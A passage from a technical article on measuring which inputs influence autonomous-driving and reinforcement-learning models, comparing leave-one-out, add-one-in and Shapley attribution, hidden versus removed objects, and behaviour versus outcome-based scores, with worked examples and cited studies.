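- **Hide random inputs during the original training.** The model then learns what a gap means, and no second model is necessary. This has to happen before release. Roelofs and colleagues tried a version of it by randomly dropping a tenth of the stationary road users. For one model, the disturbance from deleting irrelevant road users fell from 0.226 to 0.183 metres, and the ordinary prediction error fell too. Dropping road users of every kind helped less and made the ordinary predictions worse.
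- **Train a second model to imitate the first when inputs are missing.** The original model stays as it is, but the scores now describe the imitation and inherit its errors.
- **Train a separate model for every combination of inputs.** With 20 objects, leave-one-out attribution alone would require 20 extra models. All combinations would require more than a million.
- **Fill the gap with samples from a generative model.** This suits images, but such a model is harder to train than an imitation, and every sample requires another forward pass of the driving model.

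Vision transformers make it easier to leave out part of an image. They cut the image into patches and treat each patch as a separate entry, so an engineer can drop the patches that cover an object without choosing a colour to fill the gap. Jain and colleagues found that such a network, without any retraining, usually kept its original answer even when large parts of the image were missing.

An engineer could in principle drop Alpamayo's image cells in the same way, but would need access to the inside of the model and would have to drop the cells before the network mixes information between them. Jain and colleagues tested only classifiers, so their experiments don't establish that a driving model would tolerate missing cells equally well.

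### Hidden from the model or removed from the scene

Suppose an engineer deletes a pedestrian from a planner's input list while the pedestrian is crossing the road. The planner receives the same numbers as it would on an empty road. One forward pass therefore gives the same plan, and the same score, whether the pedestrian is hidden from the model or removed from the scene.

Hiding a pedestrian from the planner and removing them from the scene give different results once the plan moves the car, because the car can still hit a hidden pedestrian. Suppose we run 100 rollouts of each kind and get 5 collisions when the planner receives the pedestrian, 60 when the pedestrian is hidden and none when the pedestrian is removed. Information about the pedestrian then prevents 55 collisions. An engineer who only ran the removal would find a difference of 5 and might conclude that the pedestrian hardly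 mattered to the planner, even though the planner was avoiding the pedestrian nearly every time.

Hiding an object also reproduces a real failure, because driving software sometimes fails to detect objects. In a simulation described in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), the Apollo driving system planned its path with a pedestrian in view, lost track of the pedestrian at close range and then hit them. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) attributes between 10.6% and 20.7% of collisions, depending on the planner, to objects the planner had not detected.

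Researchers who simulate such failures keep the true scene separate from the one the driving software receives. In *PEM* (2023), a pedestrian walks out in front of the car and will be hit unless the car reacts, while the driving software receives an object list with artificial errors. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) does the same when it counts missed braking. The braking controller acts on the objects that the perception software reports, but the simulator's true state determines whether the car should have braked. If the scoring also relied on the reported objects, it would not count a failure to brake for a pedestrian missing from them.

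Cercola and colleagues ran the other kind of experiment, in which the object itself is either present in the world or absent. They placed a stationary vehicle in the car's lane in 24 reconstructions of real scenes and let Alpamayo 1.5 drive. The share of rollouts with a frontal collision was 54.2 percentage points higher with the vehicle than without it, although the car had enough room to stop. This shows that the model handles such obstacles badly. They would need a third set of rollouts, with the vehicle in the lane but missing from the camera images, to find out how many further collisions the model's response to the vehicle prevented.

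### Six driving models without the pedestrian

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used repainting to test whether six released driving models respond to pedestrians. SimLingo, AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 are VLAs, while LTF, DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2 plan from a bird's-eye view that they compute from sensor data. The test images came from real recordings with a pedestrian close to the car's path.

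The researchers outlined the pedestrian in the front-camera image, widened the outline by nine pixels and had a program repaint the area. For DiffusionDriveV2, which also uses lidar, they deleted the points inside the pedestrian's box. A separate object detector found the pedestrian in every original image but in only 8.5% of the repainted ones.

They also measured how much repainting itself affects the plans. Pasting repainted patches onto empty road changed the plans 5% to 17% as much as removing a pedestrian did. This control is worth copying in any study that repaints images, because it applies the same edit without removing an object.

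For comparison they made a second edit that should leave the plan alone. It darkens the image, drains some of the colour and adds a blue tint and noise, so that the scene looks roughly like night. The pedestrian remains visible, and the detector still found 89.9% of them. Each edit gives a displacement:

$$F = d\big(f(x),\ f(x_{\text{no pedestrian}})\big) \qquad I = d\big(f(x),\ f(x_{\text{dark}})\big)$$

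where $d$ is the ADE between two plans over 2.5 seconds. $F$ is an ordinary leave-one-out score for the pedestrian. $I$ measures how far the plan moves for a reason that has nothing to do with the pedestrian. A model that responds to pedestrians and ignores lighting would have a ratio $F/I$ far above 1.

| Model | Planned distance relative to a human driver | Average $F$ divided by average $I$ | Collisions at 8 m/s, pedestrian visible | Collisions at 8 m/s, pedestrian painted out |
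|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.23 | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.23 | 9.9% | 10.7% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.23 | 40.5% | 36.6% |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.44 | 32.1% | 29.8% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.25 | 11.2% | 11.2% |

All six models changed their plans more when the image was darkened than when the pedestrian was removed. The comparison is somewhat harsh, since darkening alters every pixel and the removal alters only a small area. A careful driver might also slow down at night, but that can't explain why DiffusionDrive, SimLingo and LTF planned to drive 37%, 16% and 12% faster in the darkened images.

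For the table's collision columns, Yang and colleagues checked every plan against the path the pedestrian actually walked, even when they had removed the pedestrian from the images given to the model. If the models had been using the pedestrian to avoid a collision, removing the pedestrian should have raised the collision rate sharply. No rate changed by more than 3.9 percentage points, and the rates for SimLingo and AutoVLA fell. The collision rate depended more on how far a model planned to drive. DiffusionDrive's plans, for example, were usually too short to reach the pedestrian.

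The researchers checked whether the plans at least moved in the right direction in 246 scenes from Singapore. They counted a response as avoidance only if the plan moved by at least half a metre and ended up half a metre farther from the pedestrian. In most of these scenes the real car was standing still, so a plan that didn't move was usually correct. They therefore ran the models again with the input speed set to 4 and 8 m/s, and selected the 787 cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian in the input came within a metre of that pedestrian. Only 15 of those cases (1.9%) counted as avoidance.

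Changing the speed also creates an unfamiliar input, because images from a stationary car are now paired with a speed of 8 m/s. The rate was the same with unaltered speeds, but this came from only 53 cases, one of which showed avoidance. SimLingo was at a further disadvantage because it learned to drive in CARLA, not on real images. The test was also open-loop, so it could not show whether a model would brake later, when the pedestrian was closer. The results are good evidence that a single plan from these models depends little on a nearby pedestrian, but weaker evidence of how often the cars would hit one.

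### When the reasoning changes and the action does not

Manalu and colleagues tested how removing an object affects the written reasoning and the trajectory of three VLAs (AutoVLA, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5). They read the model's reasoning for a scene, identified the object it gave as the reason for the manoeuvre, painted that object out and ran the model again.

In the scenes they inspected, the new reasoning no longer treated the removed object as present or relevant. This is encouraging because it means the text depends on what is in the images. But the new trajectory did not always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left of its lane. Without the truck, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the trajectory stayed about the same.

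A leave-one-out score based on the text would rank that truck as a major influence, while one based on the trajectory would be close to zero. Manalu and colleagues found these disagreements by inspecting cases, which shows that they occur but not how often. Because they removed only objects the text had named, the experiment cannot detect an object that influenced the trajectory without appearing in the text.

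When Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would move left or right, its trajectory ended on that side in only 71 of 155 unedited scenes. For Alpamayo-R1 the figure was 59 of 121. Neither rate is better than chance, though they may somewhat understate agreement, since a car that nudges left around a truck and then returns to its lane can end up on either side of where it started. AutoVLA did much better, with matches in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and 66 of 74 on another.

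The researchers also edited the text without changing the images. Changing the stated decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory by an average of 0.64 metres more than rephrasing it did. Blanking all the cameras moved the trajectory by 3.28 metres, so they conclude that the text has about a fifth of the influence of the images. But blank images are also very unfamiliar inputs, and some of the 3.28 metres may be a reaction to the blankness itself, as when black squares caused a flatworm to be classified as a crossword puzzle. The text's relative influence could therefore be larger than a fifth.

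## Inputs that back each other up or act only together

An input can have a leave-one-out score of zero even when the model uses it, because another input can be enough to produce the same plan. When Li and colleagues hid their model's list of obstacles, for example, the driving score hardly fell because the bird's-eye view still showed what was on the road.

*Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, published in June 2026 by Luca Lusvarghi, Javier Gozalvez and Pablo Urbano Hidalgo, gives an example with two cars. The ego vehicle has to give way to two approaching cars before turning left at a T-junction. If an engineer hides only one of the cars, the ego vehicle still waits for the other. Both cars therefore score zero, and the ranking doesn't show why the ego vehicle stopped.

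The same problem comes up in law. According to *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), perhaps the most common test of causation in injury claims is the but-for test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. Leave-one-out attribution applies this test to an input, and the test fails when two causes are each enough to produce the effect. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2008) discuss two fires advancing on a house. Fire A burns the house down, but fire B would have done so if fire A hadn't. Fire A therefore fails the but-for test, although most people would call it the cause.

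Halpern and Pearl solve this by looking for dependence under changed circumstances, which they call a contingency. The house burning down depends on fire A if nobody starts fire B. Similarly, the plan at the T-junction depends on the first car if the second is removed.

Inputs in larger groups can also hide each other's effects. In *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) simulated crowds of pedestrians who avoid collisions by a fixed rule. Removing some neighbours one at a time barely affected a pedestrian's path, but removing more than two of these neighbours together often changed the pedestrian's behaviour.

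This complicates the test in which Roelofs and colleagues deleted every road user that no annotator had marked as an influence. The annotators judged road users individually, but the test deleted them as a group, so some of the resulting change in prediction error may have come from the model responding sensibly to a scene in which the car would have driven differently.

### When only the combination matters

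The opposite case appears in the November 2026 attention study by Lusvarghi and Gozalvez. Two slow vehicles driving side by side block both lanes, forcing the ego vehicle to slow down. Hiding either one frees a lane, so each vehicle gets full credit for the braking.

Leave-one-out attribution identifies both vehicles here, but adding their scores overstates their combined effect. Suppose the ego vehicle plans 6 m/s behind the two vehicles and 10 m/s when either lane is free. Each vehicle scores 4 m/s, for a total of 8 m/s, but hiding both would raise the planned speed by only 4 m/s.

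### Adding one object to an empty road

The June study avoids the T-junction problem by starting from an empty road. It adds one object, plans again and measures how far the trajectory moves. This gives the add-one-in score

$$a_i = d\big(f(x_{\{i\}}),\ f(x_{\varnothing})\big)$$

where $x_{\varnothing}$ is the scene without any other road users and $x_{\{i\}}$ is the same scene with only object $i$ in it. The road, the destination and the ego vehicle's own position and speed stay the same. At the T-junction, the ego vehicle turns left immediately if the road is empty and waits if either car is present, so both cars get a high score.

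The researchers applied this to Autoware, an open-source modular driving system. They bypassed its sensors and gave the planning modules exact information about each object, including its path over the next ten seconds from a traffic simulator. Autoware then planned five seconds of driving, and the score was the ADE between the two plans. They scored the objects in 10,000 scenes at one T-junction and used the results to train a fast predictor of relevance.

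Two of their examples show how much a car's score depends on what it is about to do. In both, the ego vehicle is crossing the junction at 50 km/h. A car that comes from the left and turns across its path scores 6.1 metres, while a car that stops to give way scores zero because it did not change Autoware's plan. Human annotators in an earlier dataset had marked the stopping car as important, perhaps because it looked dangerous.

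Add-one-in scores have the opposite weakness to leave-one-out scores, because they can miss objects that have an effect only together. If the engineer places one of the two slow vehicles alone on the road, the ego vehicle can use the other lane and keep its speed. Each slow vehicle therefore scores zero for braking, although together they force the ego vehicle to brake. (A score based on path distance would still register the vehicle in the ego vehicle's own lane, because the ego vehicle would change lanes to pass it.) This particular failure could not occur in the June study's scenes, because their roads had only one lane in each direction. The researchers plan to include how objects affect each other's relevance in future work.

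### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value combines both comparisons, along with everything between them. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort fairly. To apply it, an engineer needs a number $v(S)$ for the effect on the plan when only the objects in the set $S$ are present. In the two scenes above, $v(S)$ can be 1 if the ego vehicle waits or brakes and 0 if it doesn't. With $N$ for the set of all objects and $n$ for how many there are, the Shapley value of object $i$ is

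$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

Beechey and colleagues explain the formula by imagining that the objects enter an empty scene one at a time. Each object gets credit for the change when it enters. The fraction in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the objects in $S$ come before object $i$, so the Shapley value is the object's average credit over all orders.

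Two objects can be added in only two orders. At the T-junction, whichever car is added first makes the ego vehicle wait, and adding the other changes nothing. Each car comes first in one of the two orders, so its average contribution is 1/2. With the two slow vehicles, adding the first has no effect on speed, and adding the second causes the braking. Each comes second in one order, so each also gets 1/2.

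The table adds a third case for comparison, in which two objects act independently. Each causes half of the total slowing, whether or not the other is there.

| Score of each object | Either object is enough | Only both together are enough | Each causes half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Add-one-in | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

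The Shapley value is the only one of these scores that never misses an object in the table. Its values always add up to the difference between the full scene and the empty one, $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, so we can read them as shares of a total. Leave-one-out scores add up to 0 in the first column and 2 in the second.

However, the Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2 in all three columns, so an engineer who sees only these values cannot tell whether removing one of the objects would have let the car drive on. Leave-one-out attribution correctly answers questions about a single object in every column, such as whether the car would have braked without the van. But a leave-one-out score of zero does not prove that the object played no part.

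With two objects, an object's Shapley value is the average of its leave-one-out and add-one-in scores, so an engineer learns more from seeing those two scores separately. The objects back each other up if the leave-one-out score is lower than the add-one-in score, and work together if it is higher.

With three or more objects, leave-one-out and add-one-in scores can both miss an influence. Beechey and colleagues describe a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. No party has a majority alone, but any two do. A driving model could similarly slow down for roadworks when it receives at least two of three signals: cones, a warning sign and a flashing arrow. Hiding one signal when all three are present changes nothing, and neither does adding one to an empty road. Both scores are therefore zero for every object, while each object's Shapley value is 1/3. Covert and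 colleagues point out that the simple scores each rely on a single comparison per input and so miss more complex interactions.

Shapley values can also make an important object look minor. If ten cars are approaching the T-junction and any one of them is enough to make the ego vehicle wait, each gets only 1/10, and a fixed relevance threshold might exclude all ten. A Shapley value of zero, like a leave-one-out score of zero, doesn't prove that the model ignored an object. The Shapley value may be zero because the object pushes the plan one way in some combinations and the opposite way in others.

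Shapley values also share a drawback with add-one-in scores: both require plans for nearly empty scenes, to which a learned planner may respond oddly.

### Naming groups instead of scoring objects

An engineer can look for the smallest groups of objects whose removal changes the plan, instead of dividing the credit among objects. The T-junction has one such group, containing both cars, while the blocked road has two, each containing one slow vehicle. These groups distinguish the two cases, which the Shapley value does not, and show which objects would have to be absent for the car to drive on.

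Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) define causation similarly in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*. They look for the smallest set of facts that can change an outcome, and they may hold other facts at their actual values. By this definition, the presence of both cars causes the waiting in the T-junction example, and each car is part of that cause. They note that ordinary counterfactual explanations, which use the but-for test, miss causes that back each other up.

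Holding other facts fixed matters when one cause pre-empts another. In one example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test. But Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw counts as a cause and Billy's does not.

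None of the scores in the table can reflect this distinction. They depend only on the inputs and the final output, and the bottle breaks whenever at least one person throws, so Suzy and Billy get the same score. To find a similar asymmetry in a driving model, an engineer would have to examine the steps between its input and its plan.

Woydt and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds every cause under this definition, but the algorithm needs a complete causal model of the situation. They demonstrate it on random models with up to 15 variables. Testing groups of objects on a driving model requires only additional forward passes, not a causal model.

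### A reference that misses redundant objects

In a June study, Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo rejected removal because neither car at the T-junction would count as relevant under it. In a November paper, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez used removal as the causal reference for judging attention. That paper presents removal as a way to isolate one object's influence and does not cite the June study.

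There is a reasonable case for removal in the November study, because it tested a learned planner, PlanT 2.0, and taking out one object leaves the scene closer to normal traffic than taking out all but one. But the objection from June still applies, because the reference will miss an object whenever the remaining objects are enough to keep the plan within the noise floor.

This can lower attention's measured precision, the share of marked objects that are relevant. Suppose attention marks both cars at the T-junction. Neither counts as relevant under the removal test, so both are false alarms and precision for that scene is 0%. If add-one-in scores were the reference instead, precision would be 100%.

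Redundancy can make attention look worse on precision but better on recall, the share of relevant objects that attention marks. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez calculated recall only for scenes with at least one relevant object. If the two cars are the only influences, removal identifies no relevant object and the scene is left out of the calculation. If removal identifies a third object, attention can reach 100% recall by marking that object and missing both cars.

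The problem may also occur away from junctions. On a straight road with one lane in each direction, the ego vehicle may be following a slow queue. Hiding the nearest car leaves another slow car a little further ahead, so the planned speed may change by less than the 2.0 m/s needed to count. Attention usually marks the nearest car, which would then be a false alarm. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez link the low precision on these roads to attention's focus on the vehicle ahead, whose relevance also depends on other factors, such as its relative speed. Queues could also explain some of the low precision.

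We don't know how much of attention's low precision comes from redundancy, but it would be easy to check. The researchers could take each object that attention marked as relevant but the removal test did not, and place it alone on an empty road. If the plan changes by more than the noise floor, the object is probably a redundant influence and not a false alarm. Even if many objects pass this check, redundancy cannot explain attention's low recall in scenes with two relevant objects.

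### Shapley values in trajectory prediction

Trajectory predictors forecast the path of a pedestrian or vehicle from its own past motion and that of its neighbours. Before these two studies, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, applied Shapley values to such predictors to find out whether they used the neighbours' motion, as their developers had said.

They divided up the prediction error, not the prediction itself, so a neighbour gets credit only for making the forecast more accurate. To remove a neighbour, they cut its connection to the target inside the network. To remove the target's past motion, they replaced it with a record of standing still. For each scene they kept the largest Shapley value among the neighbours, because usually only a few neighbours matter, and then averaged over all scenes:

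$$\phi_{\text{social}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{j}\ \phi_j\Big]$$

where $j$ runs over the neighbours in a scene. They called the result the social interaction score.

The score was close to zero on the driving dataset nuScenes and on two datasets of people and vehicles filmed from above. Neighbours taken at random from another time or scene scored almost the same as the real ones. This comparison matters because the largest of several noisy values tends to be above zero even if none of the neighbours matters.

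A low score could also mean that many neighbours share the credit, as with the ten cars at the T-junction. Makansi and colleagues tested this by removing all the neighbours at once, and their results make it unlikely. On nuScenes, the average error of the predictor Trajectron++ stayed the same to two decimal places. On recordings of professional basketball games, where players constantly react to each other, the error rose by 36%. The predictors could learn to use neighbours, but had hardly done so on the standard datasets. Makansi and colleagues add that a low value does not prove the neighbours had no influence in the real world, since a model may have failed to learn it.

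*Scene-Aware Explainable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction* (2024) adopted the same standing-still baseline and the same combination of maximum and average. Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, revisited the conclusion with newer predictors and found that an unchanged average can hide large effects in both directions. They calculated a Shapley value for each road user and separated those that improved the forecast from those that made it worse. The table shows the average error in metres, using the best of several predicted trajectories, for one predictor tested on nuScenes and another on Waymo data:

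| Road users included | QEANet on nuScenes | MTR on Waymo data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.116 | 0.893 |
| All | 1.053 | 0.700 |
| Only those with a helpful Shapley value | 0.961 | 0.695 |

On nuScenes, including all road users reduced the error by 6%, while including only the helpful ones reduced it by 14%. Jost and colleagues conclude that helpful and harmful influences nearly cancel out. This does not hold for the Waymo predictor in the table, where including everyone was almost as good as including only the helpful road users.

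Part of the 14% also comes from how the road users were selected. Jost and colleagues needed the true future path to decide which road users were helpful, and then measured the error against that same path. Even if each road user shifted the forecast at random, keeping only those that happened to shift it the right way would lower the error.

QEANet was trained five times with the same data and architecture but different random seeds. Repeated runs of one trained model largely agreed on which road users were helpful, but the five models agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict. An attribution score may therefore be accurate for one trained model and wrong for the next version, so an engineer has to repeat the analysis after retraining.

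## Why a changed action need not be a worse one

Suppose hiding a road sign from a driving model changes the planned turn from left to right. The left turn was a good one, so it is tempting to conclude that the car needs the sign to drive well. The argument goes like this:

1. Hiding the input changed the action.
2. The original action was good.
3. So the car needed the input to drive well.

When removing an input changes the car's action, the new action may be just as good. A leave-one-out score can't show that the car would have done worse without the input, because it measures how far apart the two plans are, not how well either would turn out.

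In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) give a counterexample that is an earlier version of their road-sign example. An agent in a city turns left if it observes a road sign and right if it doesn't, but both turns are optimal, so it would perform equally well without the sign.

If a model has no memory, and hiding an input for one moment leaves its action exactly the same, the rest of the drive will be the same too. That input, on its own and at that moment, therefore made no difference to how well the drive went. A high leave-one-out score shows that hiding the input changed the action, but not whether that change affected the quality of the driving.

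### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

The 2025 paper by Beechey and colleagues covers behaviour (the choice of action), outcomes (the consequences of that action) and predictions (estimates of an outcome made by the agent or an observer). The outcome it uses is the expected return, the average total reward that follows from a situation.

Each of these requires a different calculation when part of the input is missing. Write $x$ for the full input, $x_S$ for the part that remains, $\pi(a \mid x)$ for the probability that the agent chooses action $a$, $G$ for the total reward from now on and $\hat{v}(x)$ for an estimate of the expected return. The three quantities are

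$$v_{\text{behaviour}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(a \mid X)\ \big|\ X_S = x_S\big]$$

$$v_{\text{outcome}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_S}\big[G\ \big|\ \text{start in } x\big]$$

$$v_{\text{prediction}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{v}(X)\ \big|\ X_S = x_S\big]$$

The formulas for behaviour and prediction average over all the situations that the agent normally encounters and that match the remaining input. The outcome formula works differently. Here $\pi_S$ is an agent that acts on the partial input $x_S$ whenever it is in this situation and on the full input everywhere else. Its rewards come from the real situation, including the parts it cannot observe. (Hiding an input in every situation, which the 2023 paper also considers, can give a different answer.)

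For any of the three, an input's leave-one-out score is the value with all inputs minus the value without that input. Beechey and colleagues use Shapley values instead, and *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates them with less computation.

Their road-sign car shows how far behaviour and outcomes can diverge. Each move costs 1 point, and reaching the destination earns 10. At the first junction, the sign points right, but both turns lead to the destination in two moves, for a return of 8. At the second, the sign points left, and a right turn takes the car off the map and ends the trip. Suppose the car turns at random when it can't read the direction on the sign:

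| | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the original turn, direction visible | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of the original turn, direction hidden | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected return, direction visible | 8 | 9 |
| Expected return, direction hidden | 8 | 4 |

At the second junction, a correct turn gains 9 points and a wrong one loses 1, so guessing gains 4 on average. Hiding the direction changes the behaviour by the same amount at both junctions, so an engineer who looked only at behaviour could not tell them apart. But hiding the direction leaves the average score unchanged at the first junction and lowers it by 5 points at the second.

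The result also depends on how the car uses the rest of the sign, which shows the distance to the destination. Beechey and colleagues describe a second car that has learned to turn right at 10 miles and left at 2 miles. Hiding only the direction from this car does not worsen its performance at either junction, because it can identify the turn from the distance.

### Why a change in estimated return does not measure performance

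Running a car to the end of a trip for every hidden input is slow. Agents trained by reinforcement learning often have a value function, which estimates the expected return from the current input. An engineer could instead hide an input from the value function and record how much the estimate changes. Several earlier studies did this with SHAP, a software package for Shapley values.

Beechey and colleagues show that this explains the prediction rather than the performance. Their first example is a grid with two squares in the lower row (states 1 and 2), two in the upper row (states 3 and 4) and a goal beyond the upper row. Each move costs 1 point and reaching the goal earns 10. The agent starts in the lower row, and the best action is always to go north, so the return is 8 from the lower row and 9 from the upper row.

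The agent's input consists of its coordinates, $x$ and $y$. To find the Shapley value of $y$ in state 1, they add $y$ in both possible orders:

- **Before $x$.** With neither coordinate, the agent could be in any of the four squares, so the estimated return is 8.5. Adding $y$ narrows this to the lower row, where the return is 8. The change is −0.5.
- **After $x$.** With $x$ alone, the agent could be in state 1 or state 3, and the estimate is again 8.5. Adding $y$ identifies state 1 and lowers the estimate to 8. The change is again −0.5.

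The Shapley value of $y$ is therefore −0.5, even though the coordinate does not harm the agent. The agent goes north with or without it and earns 8 either way, so its contribution to performance is zero. The estimate falls only because the lower row is farther from the goal.

The opposite mistake is also possible. In noughts and crosses, an optimal player always draws against a perfect opponent. If a draw is worth zero, the value function returns zero for every position, and hiding squares from it never changes the estimate. Yet when the opponent has two marks in a line, the player must see them to block the third. The outcome calculation gives those two squares the most credit, while the prediction calculation gives no credit to any square.

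In *Pictura*, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) trained a driving model, Alberti, on simple rendered camera views in a simulator full of copies of the model. They removed one nearby road user at a time from its input, 88,000 times across 16 scenes, and separately measured the change in its behaviour (the probability of braking) and in its prediction (the estimated return). Both changes shrank as more of the road user was hidden behind other objects, and reached zero when none of it was visible. A comparison model that received exact positions from the simulator still reacted to road users that no camera could have shown.

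This is good evidence that Alberti's decisions depend on what its cameras show. But we can't tell from either measure whether a reaction improved the driving, and the change in estimated return can have the wrong sign. If a pedestrian is crossing ahead, deleting the pedestrian from the input should raise the estimate, because an empty road is easier to drive on. But if the pedestrian is still there and the car drives on without that information, the actual return may fall sharply.

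### Acting on part of the scene

A better way to judge an input is to let the car act with and without it and measure how each drive goes. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) presents a closely related idea from cognitive science, a theory of how people decide which details of a task to think about. The paper calls the selected details a construal and the theory value-guided construal.

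The theory distinguishes between how good a plan looks and how well it works. In their example, a person plans to pull a coffee table across the living room and ignores the couch. The plan looks fine in the simplified version of the room, but the person then trips over the couch. Ho and colleagues therefore judge a construal $C$ by what happens when the person carries out the resulting plan $\pi_C$ in the real task:

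$$\mathrm{VOR}(C) = U(\pi_C) - |C|$$

where VOR stands for value of representation, $U(\pi_C)$ is the expected result in the real task and $|C|$ is the number of details in the construal. The best construal leaves out anything that doesn't improve the result enough to justify the effort of thinking about it.

To test the theory, the researchers had 161 people steer a dot through 12 mazes with seven obstacles each and then rate how aware they had been of every obstacle. People were generally more aware of the obstacles that the theory selected. A further experiment used mazes with obstacles that were far from the best path but important for choosing it. The theory helped explain which obstacles people remembered, even after the researchers accounted for ten alternative explanations. An object's closeness to the path is therefore not a reliable sign of whether it matters to the plan.

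*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse et al., 2025) applies the theory to driving. Suppose a driver wants to pass a car on a highway while another car is in the passing lane and a third is parked at the roadside. The driver could crash by ignoring the car in the passing lane, but can ignore the parked car without driving any worse. Leaving out the parked car also makes the scene simpler, so the best construal contains only the two moving cars.

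They tested construals in GPUDrive, a driving simulator, using scenes from Waymo recordings. A trained driving model received only the vehicles in the construal, while all the others stayed on the road and followed their recorded paths. The value of acting on construal $C$ is the average total reward over $N$ rollouts:

$$\hat{V}(C) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t} r_t^{(i)}$$

where $r_t^{(i)}$ is the reward at time $t$ in rollout $i$. For one highway scene, they show 40 rollouts under each of three conditions:

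- **The model receives every vehicle.** It drives around a vehicle ahead, which it has to pass to reach its goal.
- **The model receives only the vehicle ahead.** It takes much the same paths, and Banerjee and colleagues call the result near-optimal.
- **The model receives only a vehicle behind it, which has no effect on its plan.** It tries to drive straight to the goal and crashes.

Seeing only the vehicle ahead was therefore nearly enough for the car to drive well in this scene, but seeing only the vehicle behind was not. This add-one-in test measures the return instead of the distance between plans. The hidden vehicles stay in the world, so the car can still hit them.

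The method also shares the main weakness of add-one-in tests. Banerjee and colleagues calculated returns only for construals with a single vehicle, so two slow vehicles blocking both lanes could each get a low return even though the model needs both.

The penalty on size causes a different problem when inputs are redundant. If two cars clear a junction at the same moment, waiting for either one is enough, so the best construal contains only one of them. The other may still affect the plan in the same way. Value-guided construal can identify a small set of objects sufficient for good driving, but it may leave out relevant ones.

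### The lorry example with returns

In the invented scene with the slow lorry, hiding the lorry made the model speed up in its own lane, and hiding the distant car made it pull out to overtake. Now suppose the engineer runs rollouts in which one object stays on the road but the model doesn't receive it at any point. The returns below are also invented:

| Object hidden from the model | Leave-one-out relevance | Average return | Return lost |
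|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90 | – |
| Slow lorry | 2.0 | −100 | 190 |
| Distant car | 1.6 | 94 | −4 |
| Parked van | 0 | 90 | 0 |

With the lorry hidden from its input, the model accelerates and drives into the back of the lorry. With only the distant car hidden, it overtakes the lorry with plenty of room and arrives sooner. Hiding the van does not change how the model drives.

The leave-one-out ranking puts the lorry first, the distant car a close second and the van last. Ranking the objects by lost return keeps the lorry first but puts the van second and the distant car last. The distant car had a large effect on the plan, and the effect was slightly harmful.

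That negative number is useful for debugging. If the model were choosing the best possible action for this reward, hiding an input could not raise the expected return. The rise from 90 to 94 therefore means the model is not optimal, and the changed plan shows that it stays behind the lorry because of a car too far away to be a problem. The leave-one-out score alone would have made the distant car look like a sensible reason to stay in lane.

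A negative Shapley value is weaker evidence of a fault, because it also covers cases in which other inputs are missing. Beechey and colleagues found that the passenger's destination had a negative value for an optimal taxi agent that had not yet picked up the passenger. The value was negative because an agent that knows the destination but not where the passenger is waiting is more likely to drive to the destination too early. The agent does not make this mistake when it has all its inputs.

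Incorrect information can also improve a decision by accident. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) analyses planners that choose the action with the highest expected utility, given the output of the car's sensing software. Some errors in that output leave the comparison between two actions unchanged, some favour the worse action, and some increase the better action's lead. The size of an error alone therefore doesn't determine whether it does harm.

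### How closely changes in action track performance

These examples show that an input can change the action without improving the result, but not how often this happens. *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) provides some evidence from a simulated robot arm performing 30 tasks. The arm's model receives images from two cameras, the arm's position and a written instruction. Kim and Park divided each task into phases and treated each type of input during each phase as one unit.

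They ranked the units in several ways, hid the one to five highest-ranked units and ran the task again. A good ranking should make the arm fail. The figures below summarise the loss of success, so higher is better:

| Ranking method | Loss of success |
|---|---|
| Shapley value for task success | 0.810 |
| Leave-one-out score for task success | 0.780 |
| Immediate change in action | 0.670 |
| Random order | 0.278 |

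Ranking by change in action did much better than chance, so it was a useful rough guide to what the arm needed. The success-based rankings did better still, but the test favours them because it also measures success. When Kim and Park compared the methods task by task, the Shapley ranking had a statistically clear advantage over the action-based ranking, but not over the leave-one-out ranking. When they kept only the highest-ranked units and hid everything else, the arm nearly always failed, whichever ranking they used.

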